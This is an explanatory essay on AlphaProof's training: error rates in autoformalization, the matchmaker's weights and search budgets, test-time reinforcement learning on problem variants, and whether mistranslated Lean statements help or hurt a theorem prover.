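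The choice of judge matters even more. For the same Herald translations, an automated judge based on language models gave a faithfulness score of 97.5%, while experts gave 62.7%. For Kimina-Autoformalizer, the automated judge gave 98.4% and the experts 90.6%. In these tests each formalizer had up to 128 attempts per problem, and the experts read only the first attempt that Lean accepted. If the automated judge could pick from all 128, part of the gap comes from this difference in procedure. With a single attempt per problem, the automated judge was stricter than the experts, giving Kimina-Autoformalizer 58.6% compared with their 88.1%. So a language model's faithfulness score can be too high or too low.

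Zhang and colleagues used stricter automated judging, which required high marks from two different models. A human expert checked 70 translations that both models had accepted and found 67 faithful. If the other translations that both models accepted have the same error rate, about 30% of the translations Lean accepted are unfaithful.

They also traced errors to repeated repair, which tends to remove whatever Lean rejects, sometimes including the difficult part of the statement. Without any tools, GPT-5.2 produced only 54 translations that Lean accepted, and the judges rejected 9 of those. When the model received Lean's error messages and could try again, Lean accepted 203, but the judges rejected 76. Across the versions of the agent that had this feedback, 82.9% of translations that took one or two steps passed the judges, compared with 11.5% of those that took 19 to 24. It is unclear whether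 AlphaProof's formalizer received Lean's error messages.

Error rates also depend on the subject. Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *AIPROVER*, cite a test on research-level statements called ShadowBench, where Lean accepted 61.8% of the best agent's statements but only 11.2% matched the original in meaning. By contrast, *M2F* (2026) describes a human audit of every machine-written textbook statement that its system then had to prove, and none needed correction. The audit was part of the developers' own evaluation, but it suggests that high error rates are not inevitable.

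Newer models make far fewer mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and Lean accepted about 95% of their translations at the first attempt. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rejected 54 of these, but a closer review by other language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 itself, found real errors in only 4. That review didn't cover the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. AlphaProof was already in use by July 2024, so the error rates for older formalizers are probably a better guide to its own.

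For training, the mix of faults matters as much as the total, but these audits provide little information about it. MiniF2F's human authors mostly erred towards easy statements, but a formalizer might not. Two corpora could both be 30% unfaithful, with the unfaithful statements in one being mostly false ones that a prover disproves in seconds, and those in the other being mostly conjectures that it can spend days trying to prove or disprove.

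## How did the training schedule treat false, easy and unsolved statements?

AlphaProof had 80 million statements and no record of which ones were sound, so it used a component called the matchmaker to divide up its search. Before each attempt, the matchmaker chose a statement, whether to try to prove or disprove it, and a search budget. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, it sent these tasks to parallel prover processes, favoured statements that were neither hopeless nor routine, and gave more search to statements that the provers repeatedly failed to settle.

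Hubert and colleagues list the matchmaker's settings in their supplement:

| Setting | Value in main training |
|---|---|
| Disprove rate | 50% |
| Weight of "interesting" statements | 1.0 |
| Weight of undecided statements | 0.1 |
| Weight of fully proved statements | 0.001 |
| Weight of disproved statements | 0 |
| trust_count | 8 |
| trust_count_proved | 12 |
| Simulations (rounds of search) at the start | 250 |
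| Growth in simulations after each failure | × 1.17 |
| Maximum number of simulations | 16,000 |

The supplement doesn't define any of these terms. Most of the names explain themselves, but "interesting" and the two trust counts do not.

### What makes a statement interesting?

The weights presumably control how often the matchmaker picks a statement. If so, it would pick undecided statements a tenth as often as interesting ones, fully proved statements a thousandth as often, and disproved statements never.

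*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* describes interesting statements as those the prover has not solved or solves only some of the time. But "undecided" also seems to mean unsolved, and undecided statements get only a tenth of the weight.

The trust_count setting may explain the difference. Judging by its name, the matchmaker might not rely on a statement's record until the prover has attempted it eight times. A new statement would then start out as interesting and become undecided if eight attempts produced neither a proof nor a disproof. If the prover later began to solve it occasionally, it would become interesting again. By the same logic, a statement would count as fully proved only after 12 successful proofs.

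One checked proof is enough to show that a statement is true, so the other 11 are probably there to check that the prover has mastered the statement rather than found one proof through a lucky search. The supplement lists no trust count for disproofs, so one disproof is probably enough to remove a statement from the schedule.

All of this is inferred from the names, and other readings are possible. For example, the two counts could be the number of recent attempts the matchmaker uses to calculate a success rate. A statement would then still need several attempts before it changed groups, but not necessarily 12 successes.

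### How the weights divide up the attempts

Suppose that, some way into training, 10% of the statements are interesting, 30% are undecided, 40% are fully proved and 20% are disproved. These shares are invented, because AlphaProof's real ones are unclear. Multiplying each share by its weight gives 0.1, 0.03, 0.0004 and 0, which add up to 0.1304. Dividing each product by this total gives the group's share of the attempts:

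| Group | Share of statements | Weight | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interesting | 10% | 1.0 | 76.7% |
| Undecided | 30% | 0.1 | 23.0% |
| Fully proved | 40% | 0.001 | 0.3% |
| Disproved | 20% | 0 | 0% |

Without the weights, 60% of the attempts would go to statements the prover had already settled, and only 10% to the interesting ones. This matters because a fixed collection tends to run out of useful exercises. *STP* (2025), a paper on provers that train by self-play, cites earlier work showing that reinforcement learning on statements without proofs often levels off at a low success rate.

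With a weight of 0.001, a fully proved statement is almost never attempted again. If a corpus of 80 million statements had this mix, the matchmaker would pick a given interesting statement about once in 10 million attempts and a given fully proved one about once in 10 billion. As a group, the fully proved statements would still get 3 attempts in every 1,000. Keeping them may be meant to stop the prover from losing old skills, though the supplement doesn't give a reason.

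The calculation also assumes that the weights apply to individual statements. If the matchmaker instead picked a group first and then a statement within it, interesting statements would get about 91% of the attempts and undecided ones 9%, regardless of how many statements were in each group.

### How the search budget grows

A first attempt gets 250 simulations. Since AlphaProof samples six tactics at a time, that is enough to try roughly 1,500 tactics. Each failure multiplies the budget by 1.17, so after n failures the next attempt gets

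250 × 1.17ⁿ simulations, up to a maximum of 16,000.

The cap is 64 times the starting budget. A statement reaches it after 27 failures, since 1.17²⁶ is about 59 and 1.17²⁷ is about 69.

| Failures so far | Budget for the next attempt | Simulations already used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250 | 0 |
| 8 | 878 | about 3,700 |
| 20 | 5,776 | about 32,500 |
| 27 | 16,000 | about 100,500 |

The table assumes that failed proofs and failed disproofs both count, and that no success resets the budget. The supplement doesn't settle either point.

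The budget grows slowly. If it doubled after each failure, it would reach the cap after only six failures. Under the slower rule, the prover first makes many attempts with fairly small budgets, and the network keeps learning from other statements in between. Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof for the 2024 olympiad over a period of weeks, so a statement the prover failed on early might need only a short search later.

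*AlphaProof Paper* (2025), a reader's notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, who worked on AlphaProof, gives a similar reason. According to the notes, training began with few rounds of search and gradually added more, so that the prover solved easy problems first and didn't waste time on impossible ones. The notes may mean that the number of rounds rose for all statements as training went on, but the rule in the supplement has much the same effect, because at the start no statement has failed yet and every search is short.

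The growing budget also counteracts the weights, which limit how many attempts a statement gets but not how much search each attempt uses. In the invented corpus, undecided statements get 23% of the attempts. If the other statements are still at 250 simulations, the undecided ones use 51% of the search once each has failed eight times, and 95% once they have all reached the cap.

It is unclear whether many statements got that far. In a corpus of 80 million with the invented mix, the matchmaker would return to a given undecided statement about once every 104 million attempts, so going from 8 failures to 27 would take about two billion attempts. Statements the prover solves only occasionally could reach 27 failures much sooner, since they keep their full weight and still fail often. Each impossible statement therefore probably used little search, though millions of them together could use a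 great deal.

### Disproof as an exercise

To disprove a statement, the prover searches for a proof of its negation, using the same network and tactics. The negation has to cover the whole statement, including its hypotheses. For example, the claim that every prime number is odd is false, and its negation, "not every prime is odd", is true because 2 is an even prime. Negating only the conclusion would give "no prime is odd", which is also false because 3 is an odd prime. The prover could then prove neither claim. If a statement is vacuous because its hypotheses contradict each other, the same mistake would let the prover prove both, since anything follows from a contradiction. With the correct negation, the prover can prove at most one of the two.

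Disproving a statement often takes different skills from proving one. A claim about all numbers usually takes a general argument to prove, but one counterexample disproves it. The prover has to find that counterexample and show that it meets every hypothesis but not the conclusion. Claims of existence reverse this, because one example proves that some whole number has a property, while a disproof has to rule out every whole number.

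Seeking disproofs in half of all attempts, chosen at random, wastes a lot of compute. No search can disprove a true statement or prove a false one, so at least half of the attempts cannot succeed, whatever the mix of true and false statements. If 80% of the statements were true, seeking disproofs in 20% of attempts would reduce that share to 32%, and never seeking them would reduce it to 20%.

A prover that never looked for disproofs could never get rid of a false statement. If 20% of a corpus of 80 million statements were false, 16 million of them would keep using search throughout training. Searching for disproofs at the 50% rate finds false statements quickly, but it looks less efficient later. Once the easily disproved statements are gone, the rest are more likely to be true, so more of the searches for disproofs are wasted. The supplement gives only this rate for main training, with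 no sign that it fell over time.

Because the matchmaker chooses the direction at random, AlphaProof may also spend its first attempts at a false statement looking only for a proof. If each choice is independent, the chance that the first eight attempts all look for a proof is (1/2)⁸, or about 0.4%. Out of 10 million false statements, about 39,000 would go through their first eight attempts without a search for a disproof. Their weight might then drop to 0.1, but later attempts could still disprove them.

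### What happens to faulty statements

The schedule drops obviously false statements fastest. The earlier example about natural numbers, a − b + b = a, has a two-line disproof. If the prover finds this disproof every time it searches for one, the statement takes two attempts on average, and the failed searches for a proof use about 300 simulations. AlphaProof then trains on the disproof, and the statement's weight falls to zero.

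*DeepMind's latest* describes working out that a poor translation is wrong as a useful exercise. That fits these statements, but the prover only establishes that the Lean statement is false. It can't determine whether the formalizer made a mistake or the informal problem was already false.

False statements with well-hidden counterexamples take longer, but the schedule presumably drops them after one disproof too, which is a little wasteful. Suppose a true statement and a false one are equally hard, and the prover solves each in one of every ten searches in the right direction. If a statement counts as fully proved after 12 proofs, the prover gets 12 successes at full weight from the true statement but only one success from the false one. So disproofs may make up a small share of what AlphaProof learned from, even though it spent half its attempts looking for them.

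Trivial and vacuous statements stay in the training schedule longer than obviously false ones. In the earlier vacuous example, x is both positive and negative, so `linarith` proves at once that x = 37. If the matchmaker kept choosing at random between proof and disproof, reaching 12 proofs would still take 24 attempts on average, because half of them would be attempts at a disproof that can't exist. The matchmaker could stop assigning disproofs once the prover has found one proof, which would reduce the average to 13 attempts, but it is unclear whether it does.

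Each trivial statement could add 12 proofs to the training material before its weight dropped to 0.001, while an obviously false statement added one disproof. If the formalizer produced equal numbers of both, the trivial ones would contribute far more solutions. But the proofs were short, so each added only a few examples to a replay buffer that held 60 million state-tactic pairs.

The schedule can even prioritise a vacuous statement if the contradiction in its hypotheses is hard to spot. A prover that finds the contradiction only some of the time has a mix of successes and failures on the statement, as it would on a good olympiad problem. The statement then keeps its full weight until the prover can prove it reliably.

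The same goes for true statements that don't match the original problem. The Lean version of Problem 6 from the 1983 IMO asked only for a proof of the inequality and left out the question of when equality occurs. A prover that sometimes proved the inequality would have kept getting the problem at full weight, with no penalty for the missing question. The matchmaker would reduce the weight to 0.001 only once the prover had mastered the inequality.

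Statements that the prover cannot solve are never removed from training, and the supplement lists no number of failures after which the matchmaker drops them. The earlier exercise that turned into Goldbach's conjecture would use about 3,700 simulations in its first eight attempts and then presumably lose nine tenths of its weight. After that it would come up less often, but with a larger budget each time.

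Giving up on a statement too early can lose a solvable problem. Suppose the prover can solve a sound problem only with 5,000 simulations. The problem doesn't get that many until the prover has failed on it 20 times, and until then its record looks the same as that of the accidental Goldbach conjecture. A rule that dropped every statement after ten failures would save search on the conjecture but lose the problem. The low weight for undecided statements is a compromise between saving search and keeping solvable problems.

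### Difficulty is not faithfulness

The matchmaker sorts statements by how hard they are for the prover and by whether they are true or false. Neither shows whether a translation is faithful. A faithful school exercise can end up with the same weight as a vacuous statement, 0.001, and a mistranslated olympiad problem can stay at 1.0 along with a good one.

A weight of zero is some evidence of a mistake in translation, since most textbook and contest problems are meant to be true. The schedule therefore removes one common kind of bad translation as a side effect, but only when the prover disproves the statement. The others stay in training for as long as their difficulty makes them useful.

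Comparing the many formal versions of each problem could have revealed translation errors. Faithful versions of the same problem are equivalent, so they must be either all true or all false. If the prover proves some of the 80 versions and disproves others, at least one translation must be wrong. The matchmaker's settings include no such comparison, and it is unclear whether the team made one elsewhere. The comparison would not by itself identify the faithful versions. A majority vote could also fail, because a formalizer that repeats the same mistake can produce more bad translations than good ones.

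## How did AlphaProof use variants of a problem it could not solve?

AlphaProof's schedule gives a statement more search after every failure, but the network learns only from searches that succeed. It therefore can't learn from a very hard problem until it has solved it, by which point it no longer needs to. To get around this, AlphaProof generates new problems that resemble the hard one and trains on those. Hubert and colleagues call this method test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the training starts only after the test problem has arrived. They reserve it for the most difficult problems.

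### One run, step by step

A TTRL run works on a single problem:

1. The target is a formal statement, and it stays fixed for the whole run.
2. A language model writes a large number of variants of it.
3. The prover searches for proofs and disproofs of the variants, and keeps trying the target too.
4. Every success supplies new states and tactics, and the network trains on them.
5. The updated network goes back to the target and the remaining variants. This continues until the target falls or the computing budget runs out.

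Apart from the variants, this is the same loop as in main training, and the lecture notes *Alphaproof* describe it that way. According to *AlphaProof and the IMO*, on the blog Lemmata (2025), the changes to the network apply only to the problem at hand, so the next target would start again from the network that main training produced. It is unclear whether the language model wrote the variants directly in Lean or in English for the formalizer to translate.

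*Reinforcement learning for solving a single theorem* (Rute, 2024) offers a reason why this should beat a longer search. Jason Rute, who works on machine learning for theorem proving, wrote it days after the 2024 olympiad result, before the details were public. Rute pointed out that separate searches share no information, and that even within one search tree, two branches that reach similar goals must each solve them from scratch. Training makes what one search has found available to the others. Rute knew of only one earlier system, TacticZero, that used reinforcement learning to solve a single theorem.

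His argument doesn't strictly need variants. A failed search can still prove some of the goals that the target splits into, and in Wieser's 2024 thread Rute suggested that a system could learn from those as well. It is unclear whether AlphaProof did so. But the search may prove no goals of interest, and then only variants can provide new material.

### What the variants look like

In a podcast that Rute summarizes, Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind said that AlphaProof might, for example, try the claim for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. *DeepMind's latest* adds more general versions and some only loosely connected to the target. Boulay and colleagues also list related lemmas, and *AlphaProof Paper* describes a language model rewording the question.

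An invented target shows how differently these can turn out. It is much too easy to need TTRL:

```
theorem target (n : ℤ) : 30 ∣ n ^ 5 - n := by
  sorry
```

In words, 30 divides n⁵ − n for every integer n. Here are six variants a language model might write:

| Change to the target | Variant | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker conclusion | 5 divides n⁵ − n | yes |
| Restricted domain | 30 divides n⁵ − n if n is even | yes |
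| Rewording | n⁵ and n leave the same remainder when divided by 30 | yes |
| Generalization | every k ≥ 1 divides nᵏ − n | no |
| Narrower generalization | every prime p divides nᵖ − n | yes |
| Very restricted domain | 30 divides n⁵ − n if n is 0 or 1 | yes, trivially |

The variant with 5 is useful practice because the method that proves it also proves the target. Whether 5 divides n⁵ − n depends only on the remainder when n is divided by 5, so checking n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 is enough. These give 0, 0, 30, 240 and 1,020, all multiples of 5. The target needs 30 cases instead of five. After training on a few proofs like this, the network is more likely to propose splitting by remainders, so the search will try that on the target sooner.

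Only the method carries over from a variant to the target problem. The proofs that Hubert and colleagues print import only Mathlib, so the target's proof can't cite a proved variant as a lemma. If the proof needs the fact that 5 divides n⁵ − n, AlphaProof has to prove it again.

The first generalization is false when k = 4 and n = 2, because 4 does not divide 14. It looks reasonable because 3 divides n³ − n and 5 divides n⁵ − n. The prover can disprove it by trying small numbers, which is probably a skill it already has, and the disproof provides very little information about divisibility by 30. Limiting k to primes turns the claim into Fermat's little theorem, a standard result that Mathlib contains.

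The last variant is trivial because n⁵ − n is 0 when n is 0 or 1, and any number divides 0. Lean's simplifier can prove it in one line, and the network learns nothing it can use on the target problem.

If the target is true, so is every special case of it, so only variants that generalize, strengthen or loosely alter the target can be false. Disproving a special case would disprove the target, and proving a generalization would prove it. It is unclear whether AlphaProof used these logical links directly or treated the variants purely as practice.

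A faulty variant can waste search time, but AlphaProof still has to solve the original problem to succeed. Faithfulness also matters less here than it did for the million training problems, because a variant that says "every k" instead of the intended "every prime p" is still a variant.

A narrower version of the idea uses only easier problems. Simonds and Yoshiyama (2025) had language models repeatedly break hard integrals down into simpler ones and then train on solving them. A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, went from 1% to 82% on undergraduate-level integration problems. They also use the name TTRL for a test-time version of their method. Integration suits this approach unusually well because it is often obvious how to make an integral easier, whereas an olympiad problem may have no easier version that still contains the main difficulty.

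### How many variants were there?

Hubert and colleagues write of "millions of related problem variants" in their abstract, while the student slides by Boulay and colleagues give hundreds of thousands. *AlphaProof Paper* describes a language model rewording the question thousands of times. These figures may count different things. For example, some may cover one problem and others many, or some may count the variants the model generated and others those the prover attempted.

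The computing budget limited how long AlphaProof could spend on each variant. Hubert and colleagues measure this budget in TPU-days, or days of work by one tensor processing unit, Google's chip for machine learning. The largest budget they report is 500 TPU-days per problem. Split evenly among a million variants, that gives each one 43 seconds on one chip, including training. Their smaller budget of 50 TPU-days gives each about 4 seconds. So if there really were millions of variants for each problem, most of them can have had only a brief search.

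### Shorter first searches, faster growth

The supplement by Hubert and colleagues lists some settings for TTRL next to those for main training:

| Setting | Main training | TTRL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supervised examples | 10% | 25% |
| Source of those examples | Mathlib | Mathlib and samples from the main training model |
| Replay buffer, in state-tactic pairs | 60 million | 20 million |
| Training steps | 1 million | 2.5 million |
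| trust_count | 8 | 5 |
| Simulations at the start | 250 | 125 |
| Growth in simulations after each failure | × 1.17 | × 2 |

The share of supervised examples is probably larger to keep the network from forgetting general skills while it trains on a narrow set of problems. That would also explain why the examples now include samples from main training.

In TTRL, the first search of a statement is half as long as in main training, but the budget doubles after each failure. After five failures, the prover has used 3,875 simulations and gets 4,000 for the next attempt. In main training, it takes eight failures to use about as many (3,700), and the next attempt gets only 878. If trust_count is the number of attempts before the matchmaker relies on a statement's record, both schedules use about the same number of simulations before that point, but TTRL divides them among fewer, longer attempts.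 This makes sense for a run of days instead of weeks, since the network has less time to improve between attempts.

Many of the TTRL entries contain only a dash, including those for the disproof rate, all four sampling weights, the number of successes before a statement counts as fully proved, the cap on simulations and the batch size. A dash could mean "same as in main training" or "not applicable", so we can't assume that half of the attempts looked for disproofs or that undecided variants got a tenth of the weight.

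The cap of 16,000 from main training may well have stayed in place. Doubling 125 seven times gives exactly that number, which is a small hint. The batch size, however, may have changed. A run of 2.5 million steps within 500 TPU-days leaves about 17 TPU-seconds per step, even if the search used no compute. That seems barely enough for a network with 3 billion parameters and 4,096 examples per step. Either the batches were smaller or 2.5 million was an upper limit that runs didn't normally reach.

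### Did it work?

Hubert and colleagues report solve rates by subject on two benchmarks, one of formalized IMO problems and one of Putnam problems. The first two columns show the rates for search alone.

| | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | TTRL, 50 TPU-days | TTRL, 500 TPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO algebra | 44.8% | 53.1% | 67.9% | 72.6% |
| IMO number theory | 38.6% | 61.3% | 70.3% | 75.7% |
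| IMO combinatorics | 11.2% | 13.5% | 17.6% | 20.3% |
| Putnam algebra | 26.9% | 41.2% | 48.7% | 61.5% |
| Putnam analysis | 40.1% | 43.0% | 51.8% | 64.3% |
| Putnam linear algebra | 16.5% | 16.7% | 27.8% | 38.9% |
| Putnam number theory | 27.2% | 39.5% | 57.6% | 66.7% |
| Putnam geometry | 4.3% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 35.0% |

In every subject except Putnam geometry, TTRL solved more problems than search alone, and it solved more with the larger budget than with the smaller one. But TTRL used 50 or 500 TPU-days per problem, which is 100 or 1,000 times the 12 TPU-hours used for search alone, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the variants. That would require running search alone, or TTRL without variants, for 50 TPU-days per problem, and the supplement contains no such comparison.

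The first two columns give a rough idea of what extra search can achieve, since 12 TPU-hours is 360 times as much as 2 TPU-minutes. In Putnam linear algebra, that increase made practically no difference, but TTRL then raised the rate from 16.7% to 27.8% and 38.9%. This is the best hint in the table that TTRL can solve problems that more search would not. It is only a hint because the percentages fit a set of just 18 problems, of which AlphaProof would have solved three, then five, then seven.

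The results look quite different for IMO number theory, where the extra search alone added 22.7 percentage points and the step to 50 TPU-days of TTRL added 9. A longer search might have done just as well as TTRL.

Combinatorics gained the least. Its percentages are consistent with a set of 74 problems, which would mean that a tenfold increase in the TTRL budget solved only two more. One possible reason is that TTRL needs variants that the prover can solve at least some of the time. If the prover also fails on nearly all the variants of a combinatorics problem, it has almost nothing to train on.

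In Putnam geometry, the solve rate fell from 39.5% with search to 30.0% with TTRL, then recovered to 35.0%. This may not mean much, because the last two figures fit a set of 20 problems, which would make the drop about two problems and the final gap less than one. The 39.5% could also be a copying error. It implies a gain of about 35 points from extra search, far more than in any other subject, and the same figure appears for Putnam number theory in the same column. If it is correct, training on variants may sometimes have made the network specialize in an unhelpful way, but 20 problems are too few to tell.

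### Problems that ask for an answer

Four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad asked contestants to find an answer and prove it correct. For these, Gemini proposed candidate answers, the team discarded the easily disproved ones, and AlphaProof applied TTRL to the rest, according to the lecture notes *Alphaproof*. Timothy Gowers, one of the two mathematicians who marked the solutions, described the filtering similarly on Twitter, according to a post in Wieser's thread.

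According to Lemmata, the notes' figure of roughly 100 candidates also appears in Hubert's slides. In Wieser's (2025) thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a reader quotes the *Nature* article as giving "hundreds of candidate answers". The two figures are compatible, but "hundreds" is probably better because it comes from the article itself. According to the same passage, the model was the public Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python code and was given a few hand-written examples.

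How easy it is to disprove a wrong answer depends on the problem. In Problem 1, the task is to find every α such that n divides ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ for all positive integers n. The candidate "all integers" fails at α = 1 and n = 2, where the sum is 3. Disproving "only zero" takes slightly more work, because the prover has to show that some nonzero α works for every n. This proof is also short, since α = 2 gives the sum 2 + 4 + … + 2n = n(n + 1), which is divisible by n.

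Wrong answers to Problem 6 are harder to disprove. The problem concerns functions f on the rational numbers that satisfy, for every x and y, at least one of the equations f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y and f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y). The task is to find the smallest c such that, for any such function, f(r) + f(−r) takes at most c different values. The answer is 2. The candidate 0 is easy to disprove, because f(x) = x satisfies both equations and the sum then takes one value, 0. But to disprove 1, the prover has to construct a function for which the sum takes two values, and Lemmata points out that a full solution needs such an example too. To disprove 3, it has to show that the sum never takes more than two values for any such function, which is the rest of the solution. Even disproving a candidate as far off as 50 requires some general upper bound.

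So an early filter can't have shortened the list for Problem 6 by much, unless Gemini's guesses were mostly 0. The team would then have had to choose which remaining candidates to pursue, or pursue several at once. It is unclear how the team did this. The choice matters because, according to *DeepMind's latest*, AlphaProof needed hundreds of TPU-days per problem.

More recent work tries to reduce the computation needed to handle many candidate answers. In *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two small provers to consider all the candidates in a single call. On contest problems easier than those of the IMO, the provers matched the accuracy of separate attempts while using about 16,400 output tokens per problem instead of 104,700.

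Their method can also expose mistranslations. If a problem has only one answer and Lean accepts proofs for two, the formal statement is wrong. In their example, 12 candies are divided among children who get four each, and the question is how many children there are. A formalizer dropped the condition that each child gets four and required only that the answer divide 12. The correct answer, 3, was provable, but so was 6. This test flagged 1.8% of the problems when GPT-5.6 Sol formalized them, and at least 6.1% of the statements written by smaller, openly available formalizers. It can't catch every mistake. For example, if a statement says that the set of solutions equals a given set, as in version A of Problem 1, two different answers can never both be provable, however bad the rest of the translation is.

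AlphaProof found no proof for Problem 5 at the olympiad. In this problem, a snail has to cross a grid with hidden monsters, and contestants must find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees success. The answer is 3, which most people don't expect. According to the passage quoted in Wieser's 2025 thread, Gemini had guessed correctly on all four problems, including this one. Lemmata had wondered whether Gemini missed it, after asking a later model, o4-mini-high, for 300 likely answers and not finding the right one among them. In his 2024 thread, Wieser had explained that games are difficult to prove results about because simulating a game can suggest a good strategy, but a proof by simulation would have to cover every possible strategy of the opponent.

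## Does practice on wrong statements help or harm a prover?

A variant that misstates its target can still be good practice for the target. AlphaProof's main training relied on the same idea on a much larger scale, because tens of millions of its 80 million statements may have differed in meaning from the original problems. Hubert hinted at the reasoning in his remark about approximate translations, but it is unclear whether anyone on the team has set out the full argument. It goes roughly like this:

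1. Lean checks a proof against the formal statement and nothing else.
2. A mistranslated statement is therefore a different exercise, but Lean still grades it correctly.
3. Skill at proving one statement carries over to others.
4. So a training set can do its job even if many of its statements are unfaithful.

The claim about Lean is hard to dispute. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) define the reward for a finished proof as a function that equals 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 if it doesn't. The English problem is not an input to that function.

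*ProofBridge* (Jana, Kale and colleagues, 2025) shows how widely acceptance by Lean and faithfulness can differ. Its system translates theorems together with their proofs. Compared with the model it was built from, the system scored 1.64% higher on how often Lean accepted the result, and 31.14% higher on how often the formal theorem was provably equivalent to the intended one. A reward based only on acceptance by Lean would have missed most of that improvement.

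### A wrong task is not a wrong label

Suppose a language model practises on ordinary mathematics problems, and a program grades it by comparing its final answers with an answer key. One problem asks for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. The problem is sound, but its label in the key is 5,000 instead of the correct 5,050. A model that adds correctly gets no marks, while one that mistakenly arrives at 5,000 gets full marks, and training makes that mistake more likely.

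Suppose a formalizer makes the same mistake and writes a Lean statement that the sum is 5,000. This statement has no proof, so a mistake in the prover's reasoning can't earn a reward. The prover can still earn one by disproving the statement, most obviously by working out the sum.

| What the learner does | Reward with the wrong answer key | Reward in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Works out that the sum is 5,050 | none | full, for a disproof |
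| Makes a slip and gets 5,000 | full | none |

The wrong answer key rewards bad arithmetic. The mistranslated statement rewards good arithmetic about a claim that nobody meant to make.

Training with Lean can still produce wrong labels that better translations would not prevent. For example, Kripner and Straka's interface accepted invalid proofs. A time limit can cause the opposite error. Kim and Yun gave Lean 15 seconds per proof, so a valid proof that took longer to check presumably counted as a failure.

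Some provers also write their reasoning in English before they write the Lean proof. Lean checks only the proof, so the reasoning can be wrong or irrelevant, and a model trained on both will learn to imitate both. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) tested a filter that discards examples whose reasoning doesn't match the proof. With the filter, the smaller model solved three more of the 244 MiniF2F test problems and the larger one solved two more. Differences this small could be due to chance. Even if they are real, removing the mismatched examples, which are similar to wrongly labeled ones, gained only about one percentage point.

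A mistranslated problem gives a prover the wrong task but doesn't teach it anything false. When a formalizer trains on the English problem paired with the faulty Lean statement, that statement is a wrong label, and the formalizer learns to repeat the error. The argument for tolerating mistranslations therefore applies to the prover's training set but not the formalizer's.

### What carries over

AlphaProof's network trains on proof states and tactics, without the English wording, so it can't learn a false connection between the English and the Lean. It is still unknown whether the proof states that come up in faulty statements resemble those in sound problems.

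Proving a faulty statement often takes many of the same steps as proving the intended one. In the earlier example, a formalizer declared x to be a real number instead of an integer in the equation 2x² − 5x + 2 = 0. A prover can start on either version by factoring the left side and treating the two factors separately. The integer version also requires showing that 2x = 1 has no integer solution, so the faulty version gives practice in every step except that one.

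The prover will get the missing practice from other problems if the formalizer makes this mistake only occasionally. But if most problems about integer equations contain the mistake, the prover may rarely have to use the fact that a variable is a whole number, which is central to olympiad number theory. A 40% error rate with errors scattered across many kinds of steps could therefore do less damage than a 10% error rate with errors concentrated on one kind.

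Even vacuous statements let a prover practise a useful skill, deriving a contradiction from hypotheses. Many ordinary proofs split into cases, some of which can't happen, and the prover has to close each impossible case this way. Hubert and colleagues print an example, AlphaProof's solution to a 2016 Putnam problem about an integral. The solution considers the case where a certain function can't be integrated, then rules it out by showing that the function can be.

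AlphaProof had practised mostly on machine translations, yet it solved three of the five hand-translated problems it attempted from the 2024 olympiad. So a training set with many mistranslations can produce a prover that does well on faithful statements. This result doesn't show whether the mistranslations helped, because AlphaProof could have learned everything it needed from the faithful part of the set and from its variants of the contest problems.

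### Could faulty statements teach bad habits?

A prover trained on faulty statements might learn the oddities of Lean instead of mathematics. AlphaProof's proofs do look odd. In Wieser's 2024 thread, van Doorn pointed out that its solution to Problem 2 begins with a proof by induction on the number 12, written as 10 + 2. The base case contains the whole argument, and the induction step is trivial. The 2016 Putnam proof includes a step for the possibility that there are no real numbers.

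These steps are pointless but harmless, and they are weak evidence that bad translations damaged the prover. Both statements were sound enough to allow a real proof, and the odd steps don't exploit any fault in them. Kim Morrison, another participant in the thread, took the strange syntax as a sign that AlphaProof had learned more from interacting with Lean than from reading human proofs. A prover could pick up such habits even from faithful translations.

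A more specific worry is that the network learns tricks that only work on faulty statements, such as looking for a contradiction between the hypotheses of the original problem. If one of the six tactics AlphaProof samples each time is regularly such a trick, a sixth of its samples on sound problems are wasted.

The network chooses tactics according to the proof state, so it may be able to learn to use tricks from faulty statements only where they work. Some of these tricks also help with faithful statements, as Lean's default value for divergent series did in the 2000 Putnam problem. But when hypotheses contradict each other subtly, the starting state looks like that of an ordinary hard problem, so the network has little evidence for deciding whether to look for a contradiction.

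### What does the wasted search cost?

Papers on other provers mostly describe faulty statements as a waste of computing power. *DeepSeek-Prover* (Xin, Guo and colleagues, 2024), about an early prover that also trained on machine-translated problems, reports that at least 20% of the formal statements were incorrect even after filtering. The team therefore searched for a proof and a disproof at the same time and stopped both searches as soon as one succeeded. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) also describes filtering statements and reports that this makes producing training data much faster.

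The results of Xin and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the cost. They trained on samples of different sizes from their collection of about eight million proofs. With 1,000 proofs, the model solved 24.2% of the MiniF2F test problems, and with all eight million it solved 40.2%. That is an average of about 4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in data. If 40% of the proofs had taught the model nothing at all, removing them would be equivalent to training on 60% of the data, and the loss would be

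4.1 × log₁₀(1/0.6) ≈ 0.9 percentage points,

or about two of the 244 problems.

This suggests that useless examples make little difference as long as they aren't harmful. But the curve isn't smooth, since going from 100,000 proofs to a million added only 0.4 points on these problems. The estimate also leaves out searches that end without a proof. If impossible statements take more search than others, as they can under AlphaProof's growing budgets, 40% of the statements could use much more than 40% of the computing power.

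### Subjects that translate badly

The argument for tolerating faulty statements is weak when a subject is almost missing from the training set. If the formalizer rarely translates combinatorics correctly, the prover will see too few colourings, tilings and games, and practising algebra won't make up for that. Xin and colleagues chose a similar imbalance. They concentrated on algebra and number theory, with less combinatorics and geometry, because problems with explicit conditions and clear goals are easier to formalize.

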